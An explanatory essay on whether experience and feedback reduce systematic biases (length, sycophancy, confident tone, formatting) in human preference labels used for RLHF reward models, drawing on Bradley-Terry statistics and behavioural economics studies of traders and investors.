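# Whether repeated experience with feedback removes systematic biases in human preference judgements

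## Preference labels, systematic bias and feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same request and records which one is better, and this choice is called a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use these scores in place of raters' judgements, adjusting the AI system until it produces answers that score highly.

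An occasional mistake by one rater does little harm among thousands of preference labels. But if most raters err in the same direction on a certain kind of comparison, the reward model learns the error as if it were part of what people want. Raters often do this work for weeks and may receive feedback on it, so they have some chance to stop making such errors. Whether they do is disputed. One view is that experience removes biases, another is that repetition leaves them in place or moves them somewhere else, and a third is that the outcome depends on what the task lets people learn.

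### From choices to scores

Raters usually record how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes a common five-point scale that runs from A being much better to B being much better, with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. The preferred answer need not be good, since the label only ranks it above the alternative.

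Outside vendors supply much of this preference data in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract in which delivery takes about six weeks, the first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Later batches may well be better, but clearer instructions or a change of staff could also explain the improvement, so it is not evidence that individual raters have learned.

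To turn choices into scores, developers generally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, writing r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

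The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73.1% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88.1%. The gap is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance divided by B's.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. It adjusts the reward model's initially poor scores to make those choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, strongly where the model had the order wrong and weakly where it already had the order right by a wide margin. The procedure does not record why raters chose as they did, so if they picked longer answers because of their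 length, the fit improves when scores rise with length.

### Bias, noise and taste

Some of the error in preference labels is noise, meaning error with no consistent direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Such noise makes labels less informative, but it averages out over many of them.

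A systematic bias shifts judgements in the same direction across cases, so collecting more labels does not average it out. The usual check on label quality, how far raters agree, cannot distinguish systematic bias from random error. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on simulated data in which people and AI models grade the same answers. A standard agreement statistic came out below zero, which looks like random disagreement, but the simulated people had given higher scores throughout. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers subtracted that constant difference. The opposite case is more worrying for preference labels. Raters who share a bias will agree with each other, so high agreement is compatible with a large common error.

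Some consistent preferences, however, are matters of taste rather than errors, and there is no reason to want feedback to remove them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify how paired answers differ, then estimated how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held equal. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informal language, while paid annotators in two research datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, penalised both. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, giving individual annotators their own weights for some features improved predictions of their choices.

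A rater's tendency to favour certain answers is a bias when it departs from the standard the rater was supposed to apply. Choosing longer answers is a preference if the rater likes them and says so, but it is an error by the rater's own standard if they meant to choose the more accurate answer and took length as a sign of accuracy. The recorded data often do not show which of these happened, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many labels express a preference at all.

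### A worked example

Suppose that answer A is worse than answer B but longer. Let d be the difference in quality, A minus B, as the rater perceives it when length plays no part, and let l be the difference in length. The length bias b is the extra weight, in log-odds, that the rater gives to each unit of length. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d + b × l)

When d = −0.4, a modest advantage for B, and l = 1, a rater with no length bias still chooses the worse answer 40.1% of the time, because the two answers are close in quality and judgement is noisy. This rises to 46.3% with b = 0.25 and 52.5% with b = 0.5. At b = 0.4 the bias exactly cancels the difference in quality, and above that the rater chooses the worse answer more than half the time.

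The table also shows the result when a developer asks many raters, all with the same b, and takes the majority view. The majority figures are approximate.

| Length bias b | d + b × l | One rater picks A (the worse answer) | Majority of 101 raters picks A | Majority of 1,001 raters picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 40.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 46.3% | 23% | 1% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 52.5% | 69% | 94% |

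In the first two rows, adding raters helps because it reduces noise and the expected share choosing A is on the correct side of 50%. In the last row, adding raters with the same b makes the result worse. The expected share stays at 52.5%, on the wrong side of 50%, while the standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 raters to 0.5 points with 10,000, so a majority for the wrong option becomes more likely.

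The bias also does harm in the middle row. The majority picks the right answer, but a reward model fitted to these labels will put the gap between the answers at 0.15 instead of 0.4, so it undervalues B. The labels on this one pair are not enough to detect the bias, because a rater with no length bias who thought A slightly better, with d = 0.1, would also choose it 52.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons however large the sample, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

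### The biases found in labels

Much of the literature on bias in human feedback measures reward models or AI judges (language models prompted to choose between answers in a rater's place) rather than humans. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people and reward models directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and kept the rest as constant as they could. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. People were, if anything, slightly put off by features that the reward model favoured. A reward model's measured bias is therefore a poor guide to b in the people who labelled.

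Length is the bias with the most evidence from people. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a collection of human preference labels, and finds that answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as their rival won 73% of the time, which it converts into a bias of 0.99 in log-odds. That conversion attributes the whole advantage to length, although the longer answers may also have been better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate length from quality. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for presentation, the same form as d + b × l, to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare anonymous AI systems. A one-standard-deviation difference in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, or about 0.08 in log-odds. The two estimates use different units of length and different controls, so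 they are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is a reason for caution about any single value of b.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred higher-quality outputs, which also tended to be longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output in 300 comparisons so that it was the longer of the two, then asked returning annotators to judge again. They estimated that about 66% of the better output's original above-chance advantage was associated with length. They do not call all of this bias, because length and quality may be partly related. Zilinskas and colleagues have the same reservation, since a longer answer can be more complete.

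Some AI judges favour longer answers more than people do, and some favour them less. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less.

A second documented bias favours answers that agree with the user's stated view, which is called sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer validated the user's claim, then checked which answer people had preferred. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests themselves.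 It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was no difference in agreeableness between the two answers.

Part of that gap is not bias, because a user who is right deserves agreement. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bias matters when the user is wrong, and there the datasets differed. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. So the bias is real in some settings but hardly a fixed property of human judgement, and it seems to vary with who is judging and what they think the job is.

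*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a related bias in 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the others, but accepted the user's framing of the problem about as often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which mainly studies how such a bias grows during training, proposes two possible causes. Raters may reward an answer that feels supportive even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception and reward the answer that confirms it. If the second explanation is right, the bias should be larger when the person who wrote the request also labels the answers, a conjecture that researchers could test.

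Recent evidence from people is more limited for confident tone. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. This is a bias in the strict sense, because the researchers could compare the judgements with the facts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes the concern in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, which notes that people judge experts' messages by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness.

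The newer figures from Movva and colleagues are mixed. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 points more often, but in PRISM, where many conversations concern contested topics, answers that asserted definite opinions won 8 points less often. These figures do not measure whether the confident answers were correct, and a hedged answer may lose simply because it is less useful. Lamparth and colleagues' result on tone comes from a reward model, not raters. When they penalised length during training, the AI system's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

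Formatting is the fourth bias. Movva and colleagues found that, with length held equal, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often in Chatbot Arena. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning when they considered formatting alone, and 11.0% higher odds when they also included length and language. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset for training reward models, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time.

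Readers may have good reason to like a list, so it is hard to tell whether their preference is a bias. In the small human study in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared formatted text with plain prose in 30 pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, which is a large difference. The human figure comes from only 60 verdicts, too few to establish much of a preference in either direction.

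### Three kinds of feedback

Raters can learn from their work only if they get some feedback on it. Developers can provide this by mixing check items, which have a reference answer, into a rater's ordinary work. The feedback may take several forms, which give the rater quite different information.

From outcome feedback, a rater learns only whether a judgement was right, or what the right answer was. In the worked example, a rater who chose A would learn that the reference answer was B, but nothing about length. This feedback is also weak evidence of bias on its own, since a rater with b = 0 would receive it on 40.1% of such pairs and a rater with b = 0.5 on 52.5%.

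Explanatory feedback is information about what drove a rater's judgements and how that differs from what should drive them. A supervisor might tell a rater that they chose the longer answer in 25 of the last 40 pairs of equally good answers, and that length should not have counted. (b = 0.5 would produce about this result.) The supervisor can give this feedback only if somebody has already looked for a length bias in that rater's record.

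Agreement feedback tells the rater whether a label matches those of other raters or of the researchers. It is easy to provide because it needs no independent knowledge of the right answer, but the other raters may share the bias. If they all have b = 0.5, then 52.5% of them choose the worse answer in the example, so a rater who correctly picks B will be told more often than not that a colleague disagrees.

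### Measuring a change in bias

A rater has become less biased over sessions if their b, estimated separately for each session, moves towards zero. Higher accuracy is not enough to show this, since a rater can become more accurate by judging quality better while length affects their choices as much as before. Higher agreement is not enough either, for the reasons given above.

To estimate b, researchers need pairs in which the longer answer is not always the better one. They can use check items whose quality difference d they know from an independent source, or they can reverse the length difference, as *JudgmentBench* does. Suppose the worse answer is longer in one set of pairs and shorter by the same amount in another, with d = −0.4 throughout. A rater with b = 0.5 chooses the worse answer 52.5% of the time in the first set and 28.9% in the second. In log-odds these are +0.1 and −0.9, and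 half the distance between them is 0.5, which is b. With more varied material, researchers can estimate b by regression. Dubois and colleagues describe models that estimate a separate effect for each grader and include length as a predictor, and a researcher could extend them with a separate length term for each rater and session.

Detecting a change in b takes many labels. With pairs of equal quality that differ by one unit of length, 100 labels from one rater give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.2. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 between two sessions of that size could not be told apart from chance. With 1,000 labels per session, the standard error of the change is about 0.09, and the same fall would be fairly clear.

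The logistic formula also mixes bias with consistency. Suppose that practice makes a rater twice as consistent, so that everything inside the brackets doubles while the relative pull of length stays the same. The chance of choosing the worse answer then rises from 52.5% to 55.0%, and a careless analyst would report that b had grown from 0.5 to 1. Researchers therefore need to compare the weight on length with the weight on quality.

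Following the same rater also guards against selection, where a group's average changes because some people leave or are removed, even though nobody has learned. Two raters with b = 0.2 and b = 0.8 average 0.5, but if the second leaves, the average falls to 0.2. A rater's b may not fall at all with experience. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts, as a hypothesis for others to test, that raters under sustained psychological strain will increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as their exposure accumulates.

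## The view that experience removes biases

The most hopeful of the three answers comes from economics, where Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. It holds that people have stable preferences but do not fully know them when they meet an unfamiliar task, and that they discover them through practice, provided that something is at stake and they get feedback on their choices. On this view, biases are mistakes that beginners make before they understand the task and what they want from it.

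Plott proposed the hypothesis to explain laboratory experiments in economics, but it also applies to preference labels. Under it, a rater with a length bias of b = 0.5 prefers the better answer but cannot yet recognise it reliably, so they rely partly on length. Over repeated sessions b should fall towards zero, and faster if the rater's pay depends on judging well. Experienced raters should also express the same preference however the question is asked, because they already had that preference before being asked.

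People who hold this view do not deny that behaviour departs from the standard theory of rational choice. In an earlier article, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepted that direct tests can reject the theory but defended it, arguing that no alternative accomplishes as much. The dispute is more about whose behaviour counts as evidence. A student making a single low-stakes choice in a laboratory is a beginner, and her mistakes may be a poor guide to those of someone who makes such choices for a living. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a defender can always blame a surviving bias on too little practice or too weak an incentive. The most useful tests are therefore those on people with plenty of practice and strong incentives.

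### Trading at a sportscard show

Many of these tests concern the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. In the usual experiment, each person receives one of two goods at random and can then swap it for the other. If p is the share of people who prefer good A, then a share 1 − p of those who receive A should trade, and so should a share p of those who receive B. The average of the two rates is (1 − p + p) / 2, which is one half whatever the value of p. If the average is well below one half, ownership itself is making people keep what they have. In Jack Knetsch's 1989 experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, only about 10% of people traded.

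List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, ran this test at a sportscard show. He gave each of 148 people, half of them dealers, one of two collectibles. One was a ticket stub from a Kansas City Royals baseball game, which people rarely trade, so participants had no familiar market price to go by. Dealers traded 45.7% of the time when they started with one good and 43.6% when they started with the other. The rates for non-dealers were 20.0% and 25.6%.

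Among the 74 non-dealers, the more experienced traders were much more likely to accept the swap. Of the 30 who made at least six trades in a typical month, 14 accepted (46.7%), compared with 3 of the 44 who traded less often (6.8%).

These results fit the same formula as the length bias in the worked example. If the two goods are equally attractive and ownership adds b to the log-odds of choosing the good one already holds, then b is the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who kept their good to people who traded it. The formula understates the effect of ownership if people's tastes differ strongly. The table applies the formula to List's counts.

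| Group | Kept their good | Traded it | Pull of ownership, b | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 41 | 33 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Experienced non-dealers | 16 | 14 | 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| Inexperienced non-dealers | 41 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 3.8 |

The difference between beginners and experienced traders is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the experienced traders had no bias. The ranges for both experienced groups include 0.5, and a bias of that size made most raters in the worked example choose the worse answer. Economists who say that experience eliminates the endowment effect usually mean that they could no longer detect it, and a moderate bias is easy to miss in groups of this size.

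List found the same pattern among people who trade collector pins. He also used auctions, in which the effect appears as a gap between the lowest price people will accept for a good and the highest price they will pay for it. In a later study (2004), he found that experience mostly affected selling prices. Experienced people asked about $17 less than inexperienced people, but offered only $2 to $4 more. This suggests beginners overestimate how much they will mind giving something up.

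List also used the difference between the two sides to propose a way of correcting beginners' answers without training them. If experience lowers selling prices by $17 and raises buying prices by $3, the true value should lie much nearer to the beginner's buying price, so he proposed the weighted average (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20. For a beginner who would pay $5 for a good but demand $25 to sell it, the formula gives a value of $8. The correction depends on the assumption that beginners would come to answer as experienced traders do if they had the same practice.

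### Learning or selection

The assumption that experience explains the difference between newcomers and veterans may be false. People who feel no reluctance to part with their possessions will probably trade more often, so they will make up much of the experienced group even if nobody learns anything from trading. People who make costly mistakes may also give up or go bankrupt, leaving the better traders in the market. Both are forms of selection, which could affect any comparison between newcomers and veterans.

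The same thing can happen to a team of raters. Suppose a developer employs 100 raters, half with a length bias of b = 0.8 and half with b = 0.2, so that the average is 0.5. Over several months, 40 of the more biased raters leave, perhaps because their supervisors sent back more of their work. The average among the remaining 60 is (10 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 60 = 0.3, which is 40% lower, although no rater's bias has changed. The average would also be 0.3 if all 100 had stayed and each rater's bias had fallen by 40%.

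| | At the start | 40 of the more biased leave | Everyone learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| More biased raters | 50 with b = 0.8 | 10 with b = 0.8 | 50 with b = 0.48 |
| Less biased raters | 50 with b = 0.2 | 50 with b = 0.2 | 50 with b = 0.12 |
| Average b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A developer who only wants better labels this month may not care which of these happened, but the difference matters as soon as the team changes. If the developer replaces the 40 leavers with new recruits like the original group, the average goes back up to 0.38. If the developer concludes that experience removes the bias and keeps the ten remaining biased raters for another year, their b will still be 0.8 at the end of that year.

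The average can mislead even if no raters leave. If the less biased raters work faster and produce twice as many labels each, the average bias per label is 0.4, while the average per rater is still 0.5. An analyst who sorted the raters by number of labels completed would find less bias among the more experienced ones. List compared frequent and infrequent traders in the same way.

List was aware of the problem and returned to one of the two markets about a year later to see how behaviour had changed. He concluded that experience played a significant part in removing the endowment effect. But people had chosen how much to trade during that year, so he had to use a statistical model to separate the effect of trading from the characteristics of those who traded. As he later acknowledged, his conclusion depends on the model's assumptions.

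### Assigning experience

In a second study with the same main title, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) dealt with this by deciding who would gain experience. In September 2007 he recruited 60 visitors at a sportscard show near Chicago who normally made no trades, and gave them the same kind of swapping test as before. He then sent about half of them into the market with about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, chosen with the local dealers so that the dealers would want them. For every trade these participants made, they received a ticket in a lottery with a $500 prize. The others went home with only the good from the test. The group being assigned changed at the top of each hour, so a person's group depended on when they happened to visit his table.

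He repeated the test in December and February with different goods. He had promised $500 each to 20 participants drawn from those who came every time, which is probably why only two people dropped out completely and one more missed the December session. The table shows the share who traded in each test.

| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received goods to trade | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 34.5% (10 of 29) | 55.2% (16 of 29) |
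| Received none | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 10.7% (3 of 28) | 20.7% (6 of 29) |

This is the best evidence in the literature on traders that experience itself changes behaviour. By February, the experienced group's trading rate was 34.5 percentage points higher than the other group's. Selection cannot easily explain this difference, because the two groups began at about the same level and few people left. However, the groups were small, and the 95% range for the difference runs from about 11 to 58 points.

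It is less clear what the participants had learned. List notes that people he had rewarded for trading over six months may have thought it appropriate to trade when he tested them again. A swapping test cannot distinguish this from a loss of bias, because someone who still overvalues what she owns but has picked up a habit of accepting trades may well swap half the time. List thought the February rate of 55.2% needed explaining because it was above one half, but 16 trades out of 29 is well within what chance would produce if the true rate were 50%.

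Training raters raises a similar difficulty. If a developer rewards raters for choosing the shorter answer, their measured length bias will fall, but this may be because they judge quality better or because they have learned what the developer likes. Raters who had only learned what the developer likes would choose wrongly when the longer answer was better. To tell the difference, the developer would have to stop the rewards and then test the raters both on pairs where the shorter answer is better and on pairs where the longer one is.

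### Investors

The stock market provides a much longer record of experience, which can be studied without an experiment. Private investors tend to keep shares that have lost value and sell those that have gained, a pattern known as the disposition effect. This often costs them money, because the shares they sell tend to keep rising.

Feng and Seasholes (2005), in *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?*, followed 1,511 customers of a Chinese brokerage from the day they opened their accounts. Chinese rules allowed each person only one account, so the records, which ran from January 1999 to December 2000, covered all of a customer's share trades from the first purchase. The researchers estimated the chance of a sale on each day an investor held a stock, then calculated the ratio of that chance on days when the stock was below its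 purchase price to the chance on other days. A ratio of 1 would mean that a loss made no difference to the decision to sell.

During their first five positions, investors were about half as likely to sell a stock that was showing a loss (a ratio of 0.48). The ratio rose to 0.62 by the 16th to 20th position and to 0.86 from the 41st onwards, so the reluctance to sell at a loss, measured as the ratio's distance from 1, shrank by 72%. The eagerness to sell at a gain shrank by only 31% on the same measure. Investors were 4.9 times as likely to sell a stock that was showing a gain during their first five positions, and 3.7 times as likely from the 41st onwards.

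If these are two sides of one bias, a single process of discovering one's preferences ought to have weakened both at roughly the same rate. Feng and Seasholes considered whether investors think about their losses as a group but about each gain separately, and found no sign of this in the pattern of sales. The cause of the difference is unresolved, but the difference suggests that improvement in one bias is not a reliable sign that a person's judgement has improved in general. For example, a rater who stops favouring long answers may still favour confident ones.

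Selection is a concern here too. The median investor took only seven positions in the two years, so the figures for the 41st position onwards come from an unusually active minority, who may have been less reluctant to sell at a loss from the beginning. Starting characteristics did matter. Investors whom the researchers classed as sophisticated, partly because they began with more than one stock and had arranged more ways to trade, were at least 67% less sensitive to losses than the average investor.

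The study offers a partial check on whether differences between investors explain the improvement. In the simplest analysis, the ratio for losses in the most experienced bracket is about 1.8 times the ratio in the least experienced. It is still about 1.7 times as high after adjusting for recent share returns, age, sex and the two signs of sophistication, so the recorded differences explain very little of the improvement. Traits that the brokerage did not record, such as patience or an interest in finance, could explain more.

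List regards several other studies as broad replications of his findings, including work on futures traders, players of an online game and private investors. One of the investor studies is *Learning by Trading* (2010) by Seru, Shumway and Stoffman. Such studies have the advantage of covering thousands of decisions made with real money. But investors who do badly can stop trading, so a study is evidence of learning only if it shows that the same people improved.

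### What the traders had learned

In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) accept that very experienced traders swap goods about as often as theory predicts, but they question the usual explanation. List had suggested that experienced traders are more certain of their preferences or of what the goods are worth, which is essentially Plott's hypothesis. Engelmann and Hollard call uncertainty about these things "choice uncertainty" and distinguish it from "trade uncertainty", which is doubt about the act of trading. A person may know which good she prefers and still worry that the other party is taking advantage of her, or that it would be rude to hand back a gift.

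They can cite a 2004 experiment by List in support of the second explanation. Sportscard traders who made 11 or more trades a month also showed less of an endowment effect when the goods were mugs and chocolate bars. Years of trading cards are unlikely to have taught these traders whether they prefer a mug to a chocolate bar, but could have taught them not to worry about swapping goods of similar value.

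If this is right, it also explains why learning in markets takes so long. People who are nervous about trading do it only when the gain is large enough to overcome their nerves, so they avoid the trades that would reassure them. In one of List's tests, the endowment effect shrank over four weekly trading sessions but did not disappear.

Engelmann and Hollard tested the idea on 74 students in Martinique. An earlier version of their article, *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (2009), describes the experiment in detail. The students went through three trading rounds, the first with coffee and rice, the second with crisps and cola, and the third with notepads and pens. In half of the sessions, trading was optional. In the other half, students had to trade to take anything home, because anyone who still had the type of good they had started with had to give it back. Each student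 then received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper and, alone with the experimenter, could swap it for the other.

In this last test, the students who had been free to trade swapped 31.9% of the time on average, a clear endowment effect. Those who had been required to trade swapped 46.3% of the time, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect in that group. Both groups had handled the same goods for the same length of time, so they had had much the same chance to learn what they liked. The obvious difference was that one group had made trades its members would otherwise have avoided.

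Three short rounds therefore achieved roughly what had taken List's participants six months. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Among the students who were free to trade, those who had traded at least twice were no more likely to swap in the last test than those who had never traded (3 out of 10 in each case). This fits the idea that ordinary trading teaches little, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

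The objection to List's 2011 experiment also applies here. Students who had lost their goods for failing to trade may have concluded that the experimenter wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard accept this possibility but reply that it supports their main point. Wanting to please an experimenter is unrelated to how much one values a DVD, so if it affects the result, the swapping test measures something other than valuation.

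Other experiments also support this view. In work that Engelmann and Hollard discuss, Plott and Zeiler found in 2007 that the endowment effect depended heavily on details such as how experimenters handed over the goods and what they said as they did so. In 2005, Plott and Zeiler had found that the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared once participants had enough training in the pricing procedure. On this evidence, much of what looks like a bias in valuation may come from participants misunderstanding the experiment.

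*Consumption Experience, Choice Experience and the Endowment Effect* (2012) separates two kinds of experience that traders normally gain together. Some participants consumed part of what they might later receive, which should have helped them learn how much they liked it, but this had no effect on their willingness to trade. Practice in choosing, before participants received anything, did increase trading. A simple version of the discovered preference hypothesis would predict an effect from both, and perhaps a larger one from consumption.

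The best evidence for List's view is probably his finding that experienced traders demanded about $17 less for the same good, which suggests that experience changed what they thought it was worth. But stating a price in an experiment often involves a complicated procedure, and people who distrust it may ask for more to be safe. The studies of traders do not show how far experience changes valuation and how far it only makes people comfortable with the procedure.

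If experienced traders have mainly lost a fear of trading, their example gives little reason to expect raters to lose a length bias, because a rater who compares two texts owns neither and gives nothing up. Practice might still help raters, as training helped Plott and Zeiler's participants, by clarifying what the instructions mean or when to record a tie. That would make their labels more consistent, but consistent labels can be just as biased. Unlike nervous traders, raters cannot avoid difficult cases, because the developer decides which pairs they see. But while a trader who goes through with a swap soon finds out that it did no harm, a rater who wrongly chooses the longer answer finds out only if someone says so.

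## The view that repetition leaves biases in place or moves them

Plott's hypothesis assumes that people have a preference to discover. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often come to a question without a settled preference and construct one on the spot from whatever is available, such as a number they have just seen or the answer they gave last time. If people then remember their answer and keep to it, practice would make their answers more consistent but no better, and an observer may mistake this consistency for a stable preference.

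A rater could go wrong in this way without noticing. Suppose that on her first morning she sees two answers of about equal quality and arbitrarily picks the longer one. When the next close pair comes up, she remembers that choice and picks the longer answer again. After a month she applies this rule quickly and reliably, and her b is higher than when she started. A supervisor who checked only her consistency would conclude that she had improved.

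### Arbitrary prices that last

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. The researchers call this pattern, in which an irrelevant number sets the general level of a person's valuations but the differences between them are orderly, coherent arbitrariness.

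To test whether experience would weaken the effect, the researchers used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. Students heard it for 30 seconds, then said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. In each of the nine trials that followed, they stated the least they would accept to listen to the noise. A random draw set the payment, and students who had asked for less than this amount heard the noise and received the money. The 10-cent group asked for 39.8 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 59.6. Both groups asked for somewhat less after the first few trials, but the researchers found no sign that the gap between them was closing.

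The gap also persisted in an auction. The three lowest bidders in each group of six to eight students heard the noise, and each received a payment equal to the fourth-lowest bid. Groups first asked about 10 cents and groups first asked about a dollar stayed far apart over nine rounds. Within seven of the eight groups, however, the spread of bids narrowed as students converged on a price that depended heavily on their group's opening question.

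First answers also seem to matter more than later ones. In another experiment, each student faced three such questions, each about a different noise. Students who saw the amounts rise from 10 to 50 to 90 cents asked for 45.3 cents at the end, while those who saw them fall from 90 to 10 asked for 63.1. If raters behave the same way, their first batch of work may shape their habits more than any later one.

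The size of these effects is in doubt. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-trial experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The group that started with the higher amount asked for 29% more than the group that started with the lower one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.25). In the original experiment, the difference was 50%. They warn that theirs was one small experiment and that the plausible ranges of the two studies probably overlap. After reviewing similar work, they conclude that arbitrary numbers do influence valuations but that the size of the influence is an open question.

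The finding is also difficult to apply to preference labels, because they are comparisons, and comparisons held up well in these experiments. When Ariely and his colleagues asked students to rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the arbitrary number had no detectable effect on the ranking. This suggests that anchoring affects raters who give numerical scores more than raters who choose between answers. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the three researchers made the stronger claim that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. If that is common, arbitrary influences could affect which option people choose as well as the price they put on it.

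### Three effects of repetition

Economists who study repeated auctions distinguish three hypotheses about the effect of experience. The refining hypothesis is that people have an underlying preference and practice reduces their errors in general. The market discipline hypothesis is that people correct only the errors that have left them worse off. The shaping hypothesis is that people move their answers towards the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no information about what the good is worth to them.

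Suppose a buyer's true value for a good is £4 but she bids £6. In the auctions economists use for these tests, anyone who bids above the market price buys the good at that price, not at her own bid. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for her next bid.

| Market price | What happens to her | Refining | Market discipline | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | Buys and gains £1 | Falls towards £4 | No change | Falls towards £3 |
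| £5 | Buys and loses £1 | Falls towards £4 | Falls towards £4 | Falls towards £5 |
| £7 | Does not buy | Falls towards £4 | No change | Rises towards £7 |

All three hypotheses predict a lower bid when the price is £5, so falling bids alone do not show whether people are discovering their preferences. Under market discipline, many people never correct their errors, because the price never falls between their bid and their true value. The market price can become accurate while many individual bids stay wrong. Similarly, a rater who is penalised only for errors on check items can keep making errors on other pairs without penalty.

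Shaping could explain some of the evidence that experience removes biases. Many of the experiments in which the gap between buying and selling prices shrank used auctions where the second-highest bid, or the second-lowest asking price, set the market price. In a group of ten, the second-highest bid is above most of the bids and the second-lowest asking price is below most of the asking prices. People who merely follow the market price will therefore raise their bids and lower their asking prices, closing the gap even if they have learned nothing about their own preferences. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler tested this in 2001 by letting the ninth-ranked offer set the price instead. Bids then fell with repetition and asking prices rose, which widened the gap.

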